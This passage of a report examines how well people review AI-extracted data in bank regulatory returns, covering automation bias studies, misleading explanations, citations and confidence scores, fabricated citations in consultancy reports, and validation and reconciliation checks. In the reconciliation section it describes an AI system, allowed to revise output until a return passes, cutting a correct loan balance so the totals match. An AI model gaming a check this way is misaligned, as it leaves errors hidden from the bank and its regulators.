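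Correcting an error is also more work than approving a value. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on a task that closely resembles checking fields. They asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check suggested carbon dioxide emissions values against tables in company reports. Each person saw ten suggestions, which the researchers had prepared but presented as coming from an AI. Some participants only had to flag a wrong value, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

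This burden is larger for a reviewer of returns. She can approve a loan's classification with one click, but to reject it she may have to find the right line, write her reasons and ask a colleague to rerun the totals. A firm could reduce the burden by letting her flag the field and having someone else correct it. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that this would help, though they tested only crowdworkers.

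The researchers also tested a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason, and making staff more sceptical might not improve their work.

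### Why a more accurate model can lower the detection rate

A better model may lead the reviewer to find a smaller share of its errors, because errors are rarer and she may trust the system more. The filed return can still contain fewer errors if the drop in the number the model makes outweighs the rise in the share she misses.

| Model | Wrong fields before review | Detection rate | Wrong fields filed |
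|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| Slightly better model | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Much better model | 50 | 40% | 30 |

With the much better model, the reviewer's detection rate is halved, but the firm still files half as many errors as before. Even without any review, it would file fewer than before, because the model makes only 50. The slightly better model makes a third fewer errors, but the firm files more than before because the reviewer misses 40% of them instead of 20%. She would have to find more than 70% for the firm to file fewer errors than it did before the change.

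The circuit-board experiment is a real example of the favourable outcome. In the last block, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects, and the students who checked after it found 3.3 of the remaining five on average. Assuming they left its correct marks in place, about 22 defects were marked. Students working alone found about 19 of the 24 in a typical block. The students with the robot were worse than those working alone at finding the defects it had missed, but fewer defects went unmarked overall.

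Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a theoretical reason why a better model might not reduce filed errors at first. He assumes that a person checks a draft for as long as the time is worth it, given the cost of letting an error through. Checking stops being worthwhile below this error rate:

break-even error rate = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find an existing error, c is the time to deal with an error that gets through, and R is the time to repair one that the reviewer finds. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with it later takes 600, the break-even rate is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

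A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and weighs the costs correctly will let errors through in 0.85% of drafts, as long as the AI's error rate is above that. She checks long enough to find about 92% of the errors if 10% of drafts contain one, but only about 58% if 2% do. A more accurate AI therefore saves her time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%, the break-even rate at which she stops checking. In this model of reviewing, one way to reduce the errors that get through is to make them quicker to find. Halving the time it takes to find an error halves the break-even rate.

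Reviewers miss more errors when they trust the AI too much. Suppose a reviewer believes that the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does. If the true error rate is high enough that she still checks at all, ten times as many errors get through as when she knows the true rate. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures drawn from company filings. When he told it that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

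His experiment had no human participants, and the theory leaves out things that matter for regulatory returns. A responsible officer has a legal duty to attest the return and can't simply stop checking when the benefit no longer justifies the effort. Reviewers also rarely know the system's error rate. Still, the theory shows that detection rates can fall because reviewers make sensible decisions about where to spend limited time, and not only because they are careless.

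### Evidence that review works

The most relevant real-world test is favourable to human review of AI extractions. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by a version of Claude and verified by a person with data extracted entirely by people, during six medical reviews that were already under way. Adjudicators who didn't know which method produced which data compared the two sets and checked the original articles where they differed. The test covered 9,341 items from 63 studies.

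| | AI extraction with human check | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Available data correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But it was slower in the review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, where the median was 85 minutes with AI and 60 without, according to Gartlehner's slides.

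These were trained people doing their normal work on documents that the reviews needed. If automation bias had badly damaged their checking, the AI-assisted data would probably have been clearly worse, and they weren't. They may not have been more accurate either. The published confidence intervals for accuracy don't overlap, but their width matches what you get by treating all 9,341 items as independent. Items from the same study are likely to share errors, so the true uncertainty is larger.

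The human-only data is also a fairly low standard for comparison, since 11% of its items had errors. The accuracy figures describe the finished data, so they don't show what share of errors the checkers caught. But the checkers did miss some serious errors, since about 75 values (0.8% of items) were invented even though a person had verified each one. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a further comparison of the two methods but has no results yet.

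*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in which five experienced reviewers summarised articles about mpox with and without OpenAI's o3 model. An expert judged all 20 summaries accurate, so the trial provides no evidence of harm, but it was too small to rule harm out. Only nine of the summaries involved the model, and nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%.

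Ziadeh and Knoche's survey of earlier research helps to explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. They count nine papers that found it and four that didn't. Many of the studies that found it gave crowdworkers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave people with relevant training tasks that weren't part of their work. In three studies, experts did a task that resembled their real job, and the evidence for automation bias was much weaker. All four studies that found none also had experts doing realistic tasks.

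This is encouraging for regulatory reporting, where reviewers usually know the subject and have to answer for the result. But it is based on a count of a few studies whose tasks also differed in other ways. Several of the studies that found strong automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact. The studies also looked at individual decisions about people such as patients and students, and a reviewer who makes thousands of small checks may behave differently. The radiologists who missed more cancers in normal work did so even though they were experts doing their own jobs.

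### What bankers say

Bankers are worried about inattentive review. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American bank professionals, reported in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% named automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Another 27% named misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval.

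About a third of the survey's respondents consider automation bias the biggest of these four problems. The survey doesn't measure how often reviewers at their banks miss errors, and most respondents probably don't know. The individual statements in the article don't show this either. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, says AI output has become so good that he can see how people might not verify it as they should. Patrick Hall of George Washington University also raises the opposite concern, that if a person needs 11 hours to verify loan documents an AI prepared in three minutes, the bank may have saved nothing.

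BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that reviewers may only skim AI output because careful checking reduces the savings the company expects. This is a consultancy's opinion, but it is consistent with the calculation that two reviewers have 22 seconds per field when an extraction is late.

### What this allows one to infer about returns

None of these studies gives a detection rate that a firm could use for its own returns. In the earlier example of 100 errors, a reviewer would miss 34 at the detection rate of students checking after the robot (66%) and 56 at that of experts checking AI ratings (44%). Both tasks differ from checking a return in ways that could raise or lower the rate considerably, so even a firm with experienced reviewers has to measure its own.

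Mapping errors seem the most likely to get past a reviewer. With 43 seconds a field, she can compare most amounts with a contract, but she can't look up the reporting instructions for every field. She will probably check the mapping less carefully, because it takes longest and requires her to keep the most in mind. With the 150 misplaced rental-company loans, each correct amount she checks may also make her more confident in the system.

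Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on text labelling that supports this concern. When people corrected a machine's labels, the remaining errors were more systematic than those people made when labelling from scratch. If the same is true of regulatory returns, a firm that moves from manual entry to AI extraction with human review could file fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them would be systematic.

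## Why well-formatted output is trusted too much

A reviewer with 43 seconds per field needs some way to tell which fields deserve a closer look. A return that a person prepared in a hurry often contains clues, such as a blank maturity date, two spellings of a borrower's name, or a question mark beside an amount. Output from an AI system rarely has these clues, because the software around the model usually requires the model to fill in every field in a fixed format.

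### A valid record with a wrong value

A schema lists an output's fields and their formats. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and software can block any piece that would break the schema. If the schema requires a maturity date and doesn't allow for a missing one, the model has to supply a date even if the agreement doesn't contain one.

Suppose the AI system returns this record for the $40 million loan to the machinery rental company:

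| Field | Required format | Value in the record | Value in the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Text | Harlow Equipment Rental LLC | Harlow Equipment Rental LLC |
| Currency | Three-letter code | USD | US dollars |
| Principal | Whole number above zero | 60000000 | $40,000,000 |
| Date of signing | Year-month-day | 2025-06-16 | 16 June 2025 |
| Maturity date | Year-month-day | 2030-06-16 | 16 June 2030 |

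All five values pass their format tests, but the system has used the $60 million facility limit as the principal. A person unsure which amount to use might have left the field blank or added a note. Without such a signal, the reviewer has no reason to check the principal before the currency.

Current models can produce almost perfectly formatted output that contains many wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling in schemas from text. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model overall, scored 99.3% for valid format but only 79.8% for correct values, and it got every value right in 46.9% of records. The best score for values was 83.0% on ordinary text and 67.2% on text from converted PDFs. These figures probably overstate the errors that would matter in a return, because values had to match exactly ("United States" was wrong if the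 answer was "American") and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The researchers' company also has a model in the ranking, though it didn't come first.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) found a similar gap. A model's 100 drafts all complied with their schemas, yet the annotators who corrected them changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

Format errors are still common in very small models, and a firm can spot them at once. In *VAREX* (2026), some of these models returned a copy of the schema instead of the document's values, or left about half the fields empty. Between two and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), misreadings, invented values and missed fields became the main problem. Frontier models, which are far larger, can still fail on very long forms, such as the 369-field company reports described earlier, but on shorter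 forms most of their errors will be inside valid records.

A tidy record therefore shows that the values are of the right type and that the reporting software can load them, but it is not evidence that the system used the right passage. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, argues that when work has an appropriate structure and a professional tone, experts assume it is acceptable and don't analyse it further. This is plausible, but it is Coney's opinion, and the experiments below test explanations, citations and confidence scores rather than tidiness by itself.

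### Fluent explanations

Many AI systems can also explain why they chose a value. For one of the 150 misplaced rental-company loans, the explanation might be that the loan belongs in item 9.a because the borrower rents out machinery and the instructions list rental and leasing among nondepository financial borrowers. This helps a reviewer who then checks the cited rule in the instructions, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation gets a clear argument for the wrong line.

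*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

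The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

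In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

When the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were not.

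The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and they got only 50% to 63% of these deliberately hard questions right. Most participants lacked expertise and had no source document to consult. A reviewer can do much better by checking the loan agreement, but if she judges from the explanation alone, she is in much the same position as the participants.

Explanations also added little in a newer experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, although they became more confident.

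*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that points to the clause that states the principal meets this condition. The explanation for item 9.a probably doesn't, because the reviewer still has to find out what the borrower does and read the definition.

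### Source citations

A citation gives the reviewer a place to look, but it doesn't guarantee that the value is there or that the passage is the right one for the field. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers took a table of data from ten documents and swapped two columns and some of the rows, which put wrong data in 40 cells. They then asked a language model to check the table. The model passed all 40 cells as correct and cited page numbers for them.

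People tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, even when the citations are bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI-generated search results on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. Some of the results had references, which could be valid, broken or invented. Valid and invalid references raised trust by the same amount. People could click on the links, and those who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results. But the experiment measured trust, not how many errors people found, and no single passage can settle a question about gun control.

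*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that naming a source raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. Nearly every field in a return is a question of this kind. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they needed to check them.

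### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with the actual share of correct answers, so that 99% of the fields with a score of 99% are right. Even then, if all 10,000 fields in a return had this score, about 100 would be wrong and the score wouldn't show which. It may also refer to something other than what the reviewer wants to know. A system could be 99% confident that it has read "$60,000,000" correctly, and be right about that, when the field should contain the principal. (A firm can also use the scores to select fields for review, which is a separate matter discussed later.)

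*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found that users disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some of the eight people interviewed took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that a very confident system must already have checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

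The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which was right for some people and wrong for others. Many also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people who saw high confidence rated the answer 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. In the same group, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence sign therefore affected people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. One of the wrong answers multiplied a force by a mass to get an acceleration, instead of dividing, a mistake that anyone who remembered school physics could have noticed.

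A screenshot doesn't let people check anything, but the 192 participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) had links and a search tool. They were asked eight medical questions and shown an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers compared three ways of showing uncertainty with a screen that showed none.

| What the screen showed | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
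|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Shading made people more likely to agree with the AI. Scores for each reasoning step didn't, but they reduced checking. People who saw them clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when no uncertainty was shown. The researchers suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer and saw less need for outside evidence. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers kept the overconfident ones to make the test realistic, so better scores might have helped more.

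Accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions if the reviewer can't resolve the doubtful cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to follow high-confidence advice but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. A reviewer of returns has an advantage because, if a poor scan gives a value a low score, she can look for a cleaner copy or check the ledger.

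### Polished reports with false content

Between October 2025 and June 2026, four consultancy reports turned out to contain false citations or claims that appeared to come from AI. These were narrative reports, not regulatory returns, but they show how much false content a large firm can release in a professional-looking document.

Deloitte wrote the first two reports. ACS's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* reports that Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for one that contained fabricated references and quotes. The other, a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government, cited fake studies under real researchers' names, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte corrected both. In August, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported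 that a watchdog could not investigate the Canadian case.

In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty programmes. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* says the report included made-up figures and cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found faults in more than 70% of the 27 citations. EY's report also gave $200 billion as the figure for both the whole market in loyalty points and unused points alone.

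KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents the following month, after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source they named (The Indian Express, *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*). KPMG said its guidelines require human oversight to validate content and verify sources.

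Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, thinks someone must have reviewed these reports before they came out, but not thoroughly enough. That is an assumption, though a reasonable one for firms of this size. He points out that comparing the figures within EY's report would have exposed the $200 billion contradiction. To catch the false citations, a reviewer had to look up the sources.

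These cases don't measure how often such errors get through, since they became known only because outsiders checked. The reports were public, and anyone could look up their citations. A wrong loan principal in a regulatory return is harder for an outsider to find, because the loan agreement is usually private.

### Showing the source passage beside the value

The simplest change to a review screen is to show the relevant passage next to the field, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the agreement for it. If searching takes 20 of the 30 seconds that a simple check needs, this would cut the time for 10,000 fields from 83 hours to about 28. It should also make errors easier to find, which in Lijo's theory means fewer get through.

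Few measured times exist for this kind of screen. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) tested a tool that lays the extracted values over the original chart. People took about 33 seconds for a chart with 15 values and 31 seconds for a chart with six. They spent most of that time lining up the chart, which they had to do only once. A firm might get a similar saving by grouping all the fields that come from the same page. But these times don't show how many errors people caught, and 15 points on a chart are easier to compare at a glance than 15 terms in a contract.

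Evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people could open a small window showing the steps behind an AI's claim about data. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. A good review screen should have this effect. The result is better than the one for ordinary references in Li and Aral's experiment, probably because the evidence was specific to the claim and easy to reach.

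*PaperTrail* (2026) had a less encouraging result. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less when a screen showed each claim in its answer beside the evidence for it, but they relied on its answers about as much as before. Several made few edits because they were short of time.

A passage can also mislead the reviewer if the system chose the wrong one. With the $60 million error, the screen would show "60,000,000" beside a clause containing "$60,000,000", and the two would match even though the clause gives the facility limit, not the principal. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to see the field's definition and enough of the clause to recognise the amount as a facility limit. Listing the other amounts in the agreement that could be the principal would also help.

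### Asking for a judgement before the value appears

A screen can also hide the AI's value until the reviewer has entered her own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such designs have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three of these designs failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. The experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own ratings and still missed most of the planted errors.

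People defend a judgement they have already made, which may be a benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This protects a reviewer whose first answer was right, but makes her less likely to accept a correction when it was wrong.

The main drawback is time, because the reviewer has to redo most of the extraction to enter her own value, so a firm couldn't do this for every field. Users may also resent it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

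It makes more sense for mapping. The screen could hide item 9.a until the reviewer records whether the borrower provides financing. At two minutes a loan, this would take five hours for all 150 rental companies. The reviewer would probably notice the misapplied definition long before the end, and could then stop and have the rule corrected.

### Marking missing evidence

A third change is to let the output show gaps, as a hurried person's work would. The schema can allow "not found" as an answer, and the review screen can mark any value that has no supporting passage. An invented guarantor would then stand out, unless the system had also attached an irrelevant passage to it.

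Software should also mark the default values it enters. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a language model drafted records about research papers, and the researchers checked them. In one pass they found 19 wrong values, all in the field for a dataset's origin. The software had entered "mixed" by default, although the papers described 15 of the datasets as human-made and four as AI-generated. "Mixed" was a valid entry, so the records looked complete.

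Blank fields are harder to support with evidence, because no single passage can prove that something is absent from a document. For these fields, the same researchers ran targeted searches of the papers. A reporting system could run a similar search for a missing maturity date, and the review screen could list the terms it searched for, the pages it covered and any dates it rejected. The reviewer could then check five rejected dates instead of reading 137 pages. She would still miss a date on a page the system couldn't read, so the screen should list those pages too.

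There seem to be no published measurements of how much these marks improve detection or how much time they take. The time depends mainly on how many fields are marked. If 300 of the 10,000 fields were marked and each took two minutes to check, the reviewer would need ten hours. If most of the marked fields were correct, she might also start to skip them, as people do in other tasks where errors are rare.

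## Validation rules and reconciliation

A validation rule is a fixed logical or arithmetic test that a return must pass. Software can apply thousands of rules in minutes and tests the last field exactly as it tested the first. But a rule can only compare reported values with each other or with a fixed standard. Checking whether those values match the bank's own records requires reconciliation, in which the bank compares them with the ledger or another system of record and explains every difference.

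### How a validation rule runs

American bank regulators issue common forms through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) and call their validation rules "edits". Banks with large trading operations report their market risk on one of the shorter forms, the FFIEC 102. The form's list of edits for 30 June 2026 (FFIEC, 2026) and a companion list (FFIEC, 2026) include all the usual kinds of test.

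| Kind of test | Rule in the FFIEC 102 | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The contact's email address must include "@" | A phone number in the email field |
| Allowed values | MR3, a multiplier, must be 3.00, 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75, 3.85 or 4.00 | 35.0 instead of 3.50 |
| Range | Memorandum item 15 should not be blank or negative | A wrong sign |
| Total | MR8, MR9 and MR10 must add up to MR14, within $1,000 | A misread component |
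| Relation between fields | MR4 must equal MR1 or MR2 × MR3, whichever is larger | A requirement based on the smaller amount |
| Consistency over time | If MR1 had a value last quarter, it must have one this quarter | An omission |
| Consistency across returns | MR55 should match a line of the FR Y-9C, within $50,000 | A correction made in only one return |

A validation rule can check one field against others. Suppose MR1, the latest daily estimate of possible trading losses, is $9 million, MR2, the average of these estimates over 60 business days, is $4 million, and the multiplier is 3.00. The software multiplies MR2 by 3.00 to get $12 million. Because this is larger than MR1, the software requires MR4 to be $12 million, give or take $1,000, and will reject an MR4 of $9 million. But if the AI system misread MR2 as $5 million and the reporting software then calculated MR4 as $15 million,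 the return would pass, because the rule only tests whether the values are consistent with each other.

European rules use a formal notation. EBA (2024) explains it with an example in which column 30 of a template must equal column 310 plus column 340. Each term looks like {tC_06.02, c0030, default: 0, interval: true}. The first two parts name the template and the column. "Default: 0" makes the software count an empty cell as zero, so a blank fails this rule only if it makes the sum wrong. "Interval: true" allows for rounding. In an example from insightsoftware's *Accuracy*, a value of 2.2 passes as equal to 3 because each could be off by 0.5, and the ranges 1.7–2.7 and 2.5–3.5 overlap. This allowance keeps correct figures from failing because of rounding differences, but it also lets small errors through. Other rules can look for patterns in text or test whether a cell is empty, according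 to the slides *Introduction to validation rules DPM XL language* (2025).

### What happens when a value fails

The FDIC's *Guidelines for Resolving Edits* (2004) explains what American banks must do when a Call Report fails an edit. A validity edit catches a contradiction, such as interest-bearing and non-interest-bearing deposits that don't add up to total deposits, and the bank must correct the data rather than explain it. A quality edit catches something unusual but possible, which the bank must either correct or explain. FFIEC's help page *Data Editing* describes the same procedure. Banks don't have to wait for a rejection, because their filing software contains the edits, as FFIEC notes in the supporting statement for the form.

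Quality edits produce false alarms. One edit in the guidelines checks that a bank's income from certain insurance activities rises or stays level from quarter to quarter, since the form reports income for the year to date. A bank that owned 30% of a loss-making insurance agency failed this test with correct data. Someone then has to write an explanation, and the regulators won't accept "Verified" or "Traced to system reports", because neither explains the unusual value.

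An unofficial count of the regulators' files by andenick, in *How the Official Call Report Rules Changed, 2001–2026*, found about 2,450 Call Report validation rules, or edits, at the end of 2001 and about 11,000 in early 2025, across all versions of the form. Regulators publish the rules, but apparently not the share of wrong fields that the rules catch.

### Reconciliation to the ledger

The general ledger is a bank's master accounting record. To reconcile a loan schedule with it, the bank first makes sure that both cover the same date, companies and currency. It then matches the loans one by one, usually by account number, lists any that appear in only one of the two records, and compares the balances of the rest. Every difference needs a correction or an explanation, such as a repayment that the bank recorded in the ledger a day late.

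A bank could compare only the two totals, which is much quicker. Some validation rules make a similar comparison within a return. EBA rule v5013, quoted in a list of questions to the EBA, adds up loans in one template and compares the sum with lines of the balance sheet in another. But the bank fills in both templates, so the same mistake can get into both. The ledger is better evidence as long as its figures came from a different source. If the bank used the same AI system to read the loan agreement and set up the ledger account, the two records can show the same wrong amount.

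Rules on reconciliation are most explicit for securities trades. British firms must compare their traders' (front-office) records with samples of the reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received, according to the FCA's *Market Watch 74*. This tests the whole process from trade to filing at once. *Market Watch 70* says that firms shouldn't rely on the regulator's validation rules to find their errors.

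Reconciliation often works badly. The FCA's *Market Watch 81* reports that data quality has improved since 2018, but that some errors recur after firms have supposedly fixed them. Mondaq's summary, *FCA Market Watch 81 recent observations on UK MiFID transaction reporting*, lists poorly designed reconciliations among the weaknesses, including some that cover only specific fields. The European Central Bank's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) describes more serious problems, found in a review of 25 large banks that began in 2016. Some key risk ratios were wrong on a large scale, and the causes included reconciliation errors and extensive manual adjustments. An adjustment entered only to make two totals agree hides the underlying error.

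### A small loan schedule put through the checks

Suppose a bank has only four loans. Harlow Equipment Rental owes it $36 million, a bakery chain $24 million, a private credit fund $50 million and the owner of an office tower $90 million. The loans to Harlow and the bakery chain belong under commercial and industrial loans, and the loan to the credit fund belongs in item 9.a. The ledger shows total loans of $200 million.

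| $ millions | Correct | One wrong balance | Two wrong balances | Wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and industrial loans | 60 | 64 | 64 | 24 |
| Nondepository financial institutions (item 9.a) | 50 | 50 | 46 | 86 |
| All other loans | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Sum of the lines | 200 | 204 | 200 | 200 |
| **Check** | | | | |
| All amounts are positive numbers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
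| The lines add up to the ledger total | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Each loan's balance matches the ledger | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the case with one wrong balance, the AI system has entered the $40 million that Harlow originally borrowed instead of the $36 million it still owes. The lines add up to $204 million, which doesn't match the total and so reveals the error. This only works because the total comes from the ledger. If the reporting software had calculated the total by adding up the three lines, it would also have got $204 million, and the test could never fail.

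A failed total doesn't show which loan is wrong. If a firm lets the AI system revise its output until the return passes, the system could cut the bakery chain's reported loan to $20 million, and the return would pass with two errors in it.

In the column where two of the three balances are wrong, the system has also missed $4 million that the credit fund borrowed in March. The two errors offset each other, so the sum is right and only the loan-by-loan comparison finds them.

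In the last column, Harlow's loan is wrongly placed in item 9.a. As with the 150 rental-company loans, the balances and the total are still correct, so no check in the table catches the mistake. EBA rule v5013 has the same limitation because it adds a template's columns together before comparing them with the balance sheet. A statistical test might pick up the jump in item 9.a.

The bank could catch the mistake by reconciling the mapping with a different record, such as a customer file that states whether Harlow lends money. This works only if the file contains that fact and someone other than the AI system entered it.

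### Tracing each value to its source

Reconciliation is much easier if the bank can trace a reported figure back to its source. Banks call this data lineage. Solidatus' *What is Data Lineage?*, a software vendor's page, quotes the ECB as expecting lineage for each data attribute, such as a loan's balance or maturity date. A diagram showing only that data flows from the loan system to the reporting system isn't enough.

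For Harlow's $36 million, a useful record would include:

- the loan agreement, with its version and the page that states the principal
- the ledger account and the date of the balance
- the version of the mapping rule that chose the line
- the calculation that added the loan to the line total
- any manual change, with the name of the person who made it and the reason

This record makes other checks easier, though it doesn't detect errors by itself. A reviewer who finds Harlow on the wrong line can pull up every other loan that the same version of the mapping rule put there. In the earlier example, this would find all 150.

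A bank can make extracted values traceable by having the model mark where each value is in the document and having ordinary code copy it. Alexander Sokol, the executive chairman of the software company CompatibL, recommends this in *Only human*, an article his company paid for. He reasons that language models retain the meaning of a long document better than its exact wording. He also suggests a checklist of fields to catch any the model has missed. The article gives no test results, but the method is simple enough to assess.

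When asked for Harlow's principal, the model might return the page number and the phrase that contains the amount. The code searches the page for that phrase. If it finds the phrase exactly once, it takes the characters "$40,000,000" from the document and converts them to 40000000. If it finds no match, or several, it sends the field to a person. Because the code copies the number from the agreement, the model can't drop a zero or make up an amount.

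The model can still mark the clause with the $60 million facility limit, and the code will then copy the wrong amount exactly. The method also doesn't help if the text itself is wrong, for instance because the scanning software turned 40 into 46, and it can't produce a value that isn't in the document, such as the outstanding balance. It therefore prevents copying errors and most invented values, but other checks are needed for errors in choosing and mapping values.

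### Which reporting rules can become code

Supervisors have already partly converted reporting instructions into a form software can use. EBA's *Annex V DPM and validation rules* (2024), part of a set of guidelines, requires a single data model that covers every reported item and identifies the concepts in the instructions. The model can specify that a column is for loans to a certain kind of borrower, but the bank still has to decide which borrowers are of that kind.

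In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) calls a condition "decidable" if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, gives the exact answer without any interpretation, weighing of degree or value judgement. Every other condition needs judgement, even if the answer is obvious to any reader. One rule often contains both kinds. Rhodes's example is a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether the firm met the deadline, but it can't determine whether a conflict is material.

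The same split applies to returns. Code can check that a negative entry has a minus sign, that an amount is in thousands of dollars, or that a balance is for 31 March. To decide whether Harlow belongs in item 9.a, the bank has to establish whether Harlow takes deposits and whether it is a financial firm. Code can look up the first in a register of banks, but the second takes judgement.

A bank can reduce how often it needs that judgement. An employee who knows the instructions could decide once that Harlow isn't a financial firm and record the decision with the reason. Code could then map all of Harlow's loans every quarter. If the decision is wrong, though, all of those loans will be mapped incorrectly. Someone also has to review the decision when Harlow's business or the instructions change.

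### Models disagree about the boundary

Rhodes tested how well four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) could sort instructions into those that code can check and those that need judgement. He used 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. In a separate labelling, a language model classed 153 of these conditions as checkable by code and 78 as needing judgement. Because no human did this labelling, the 153 is only a rough reference point.

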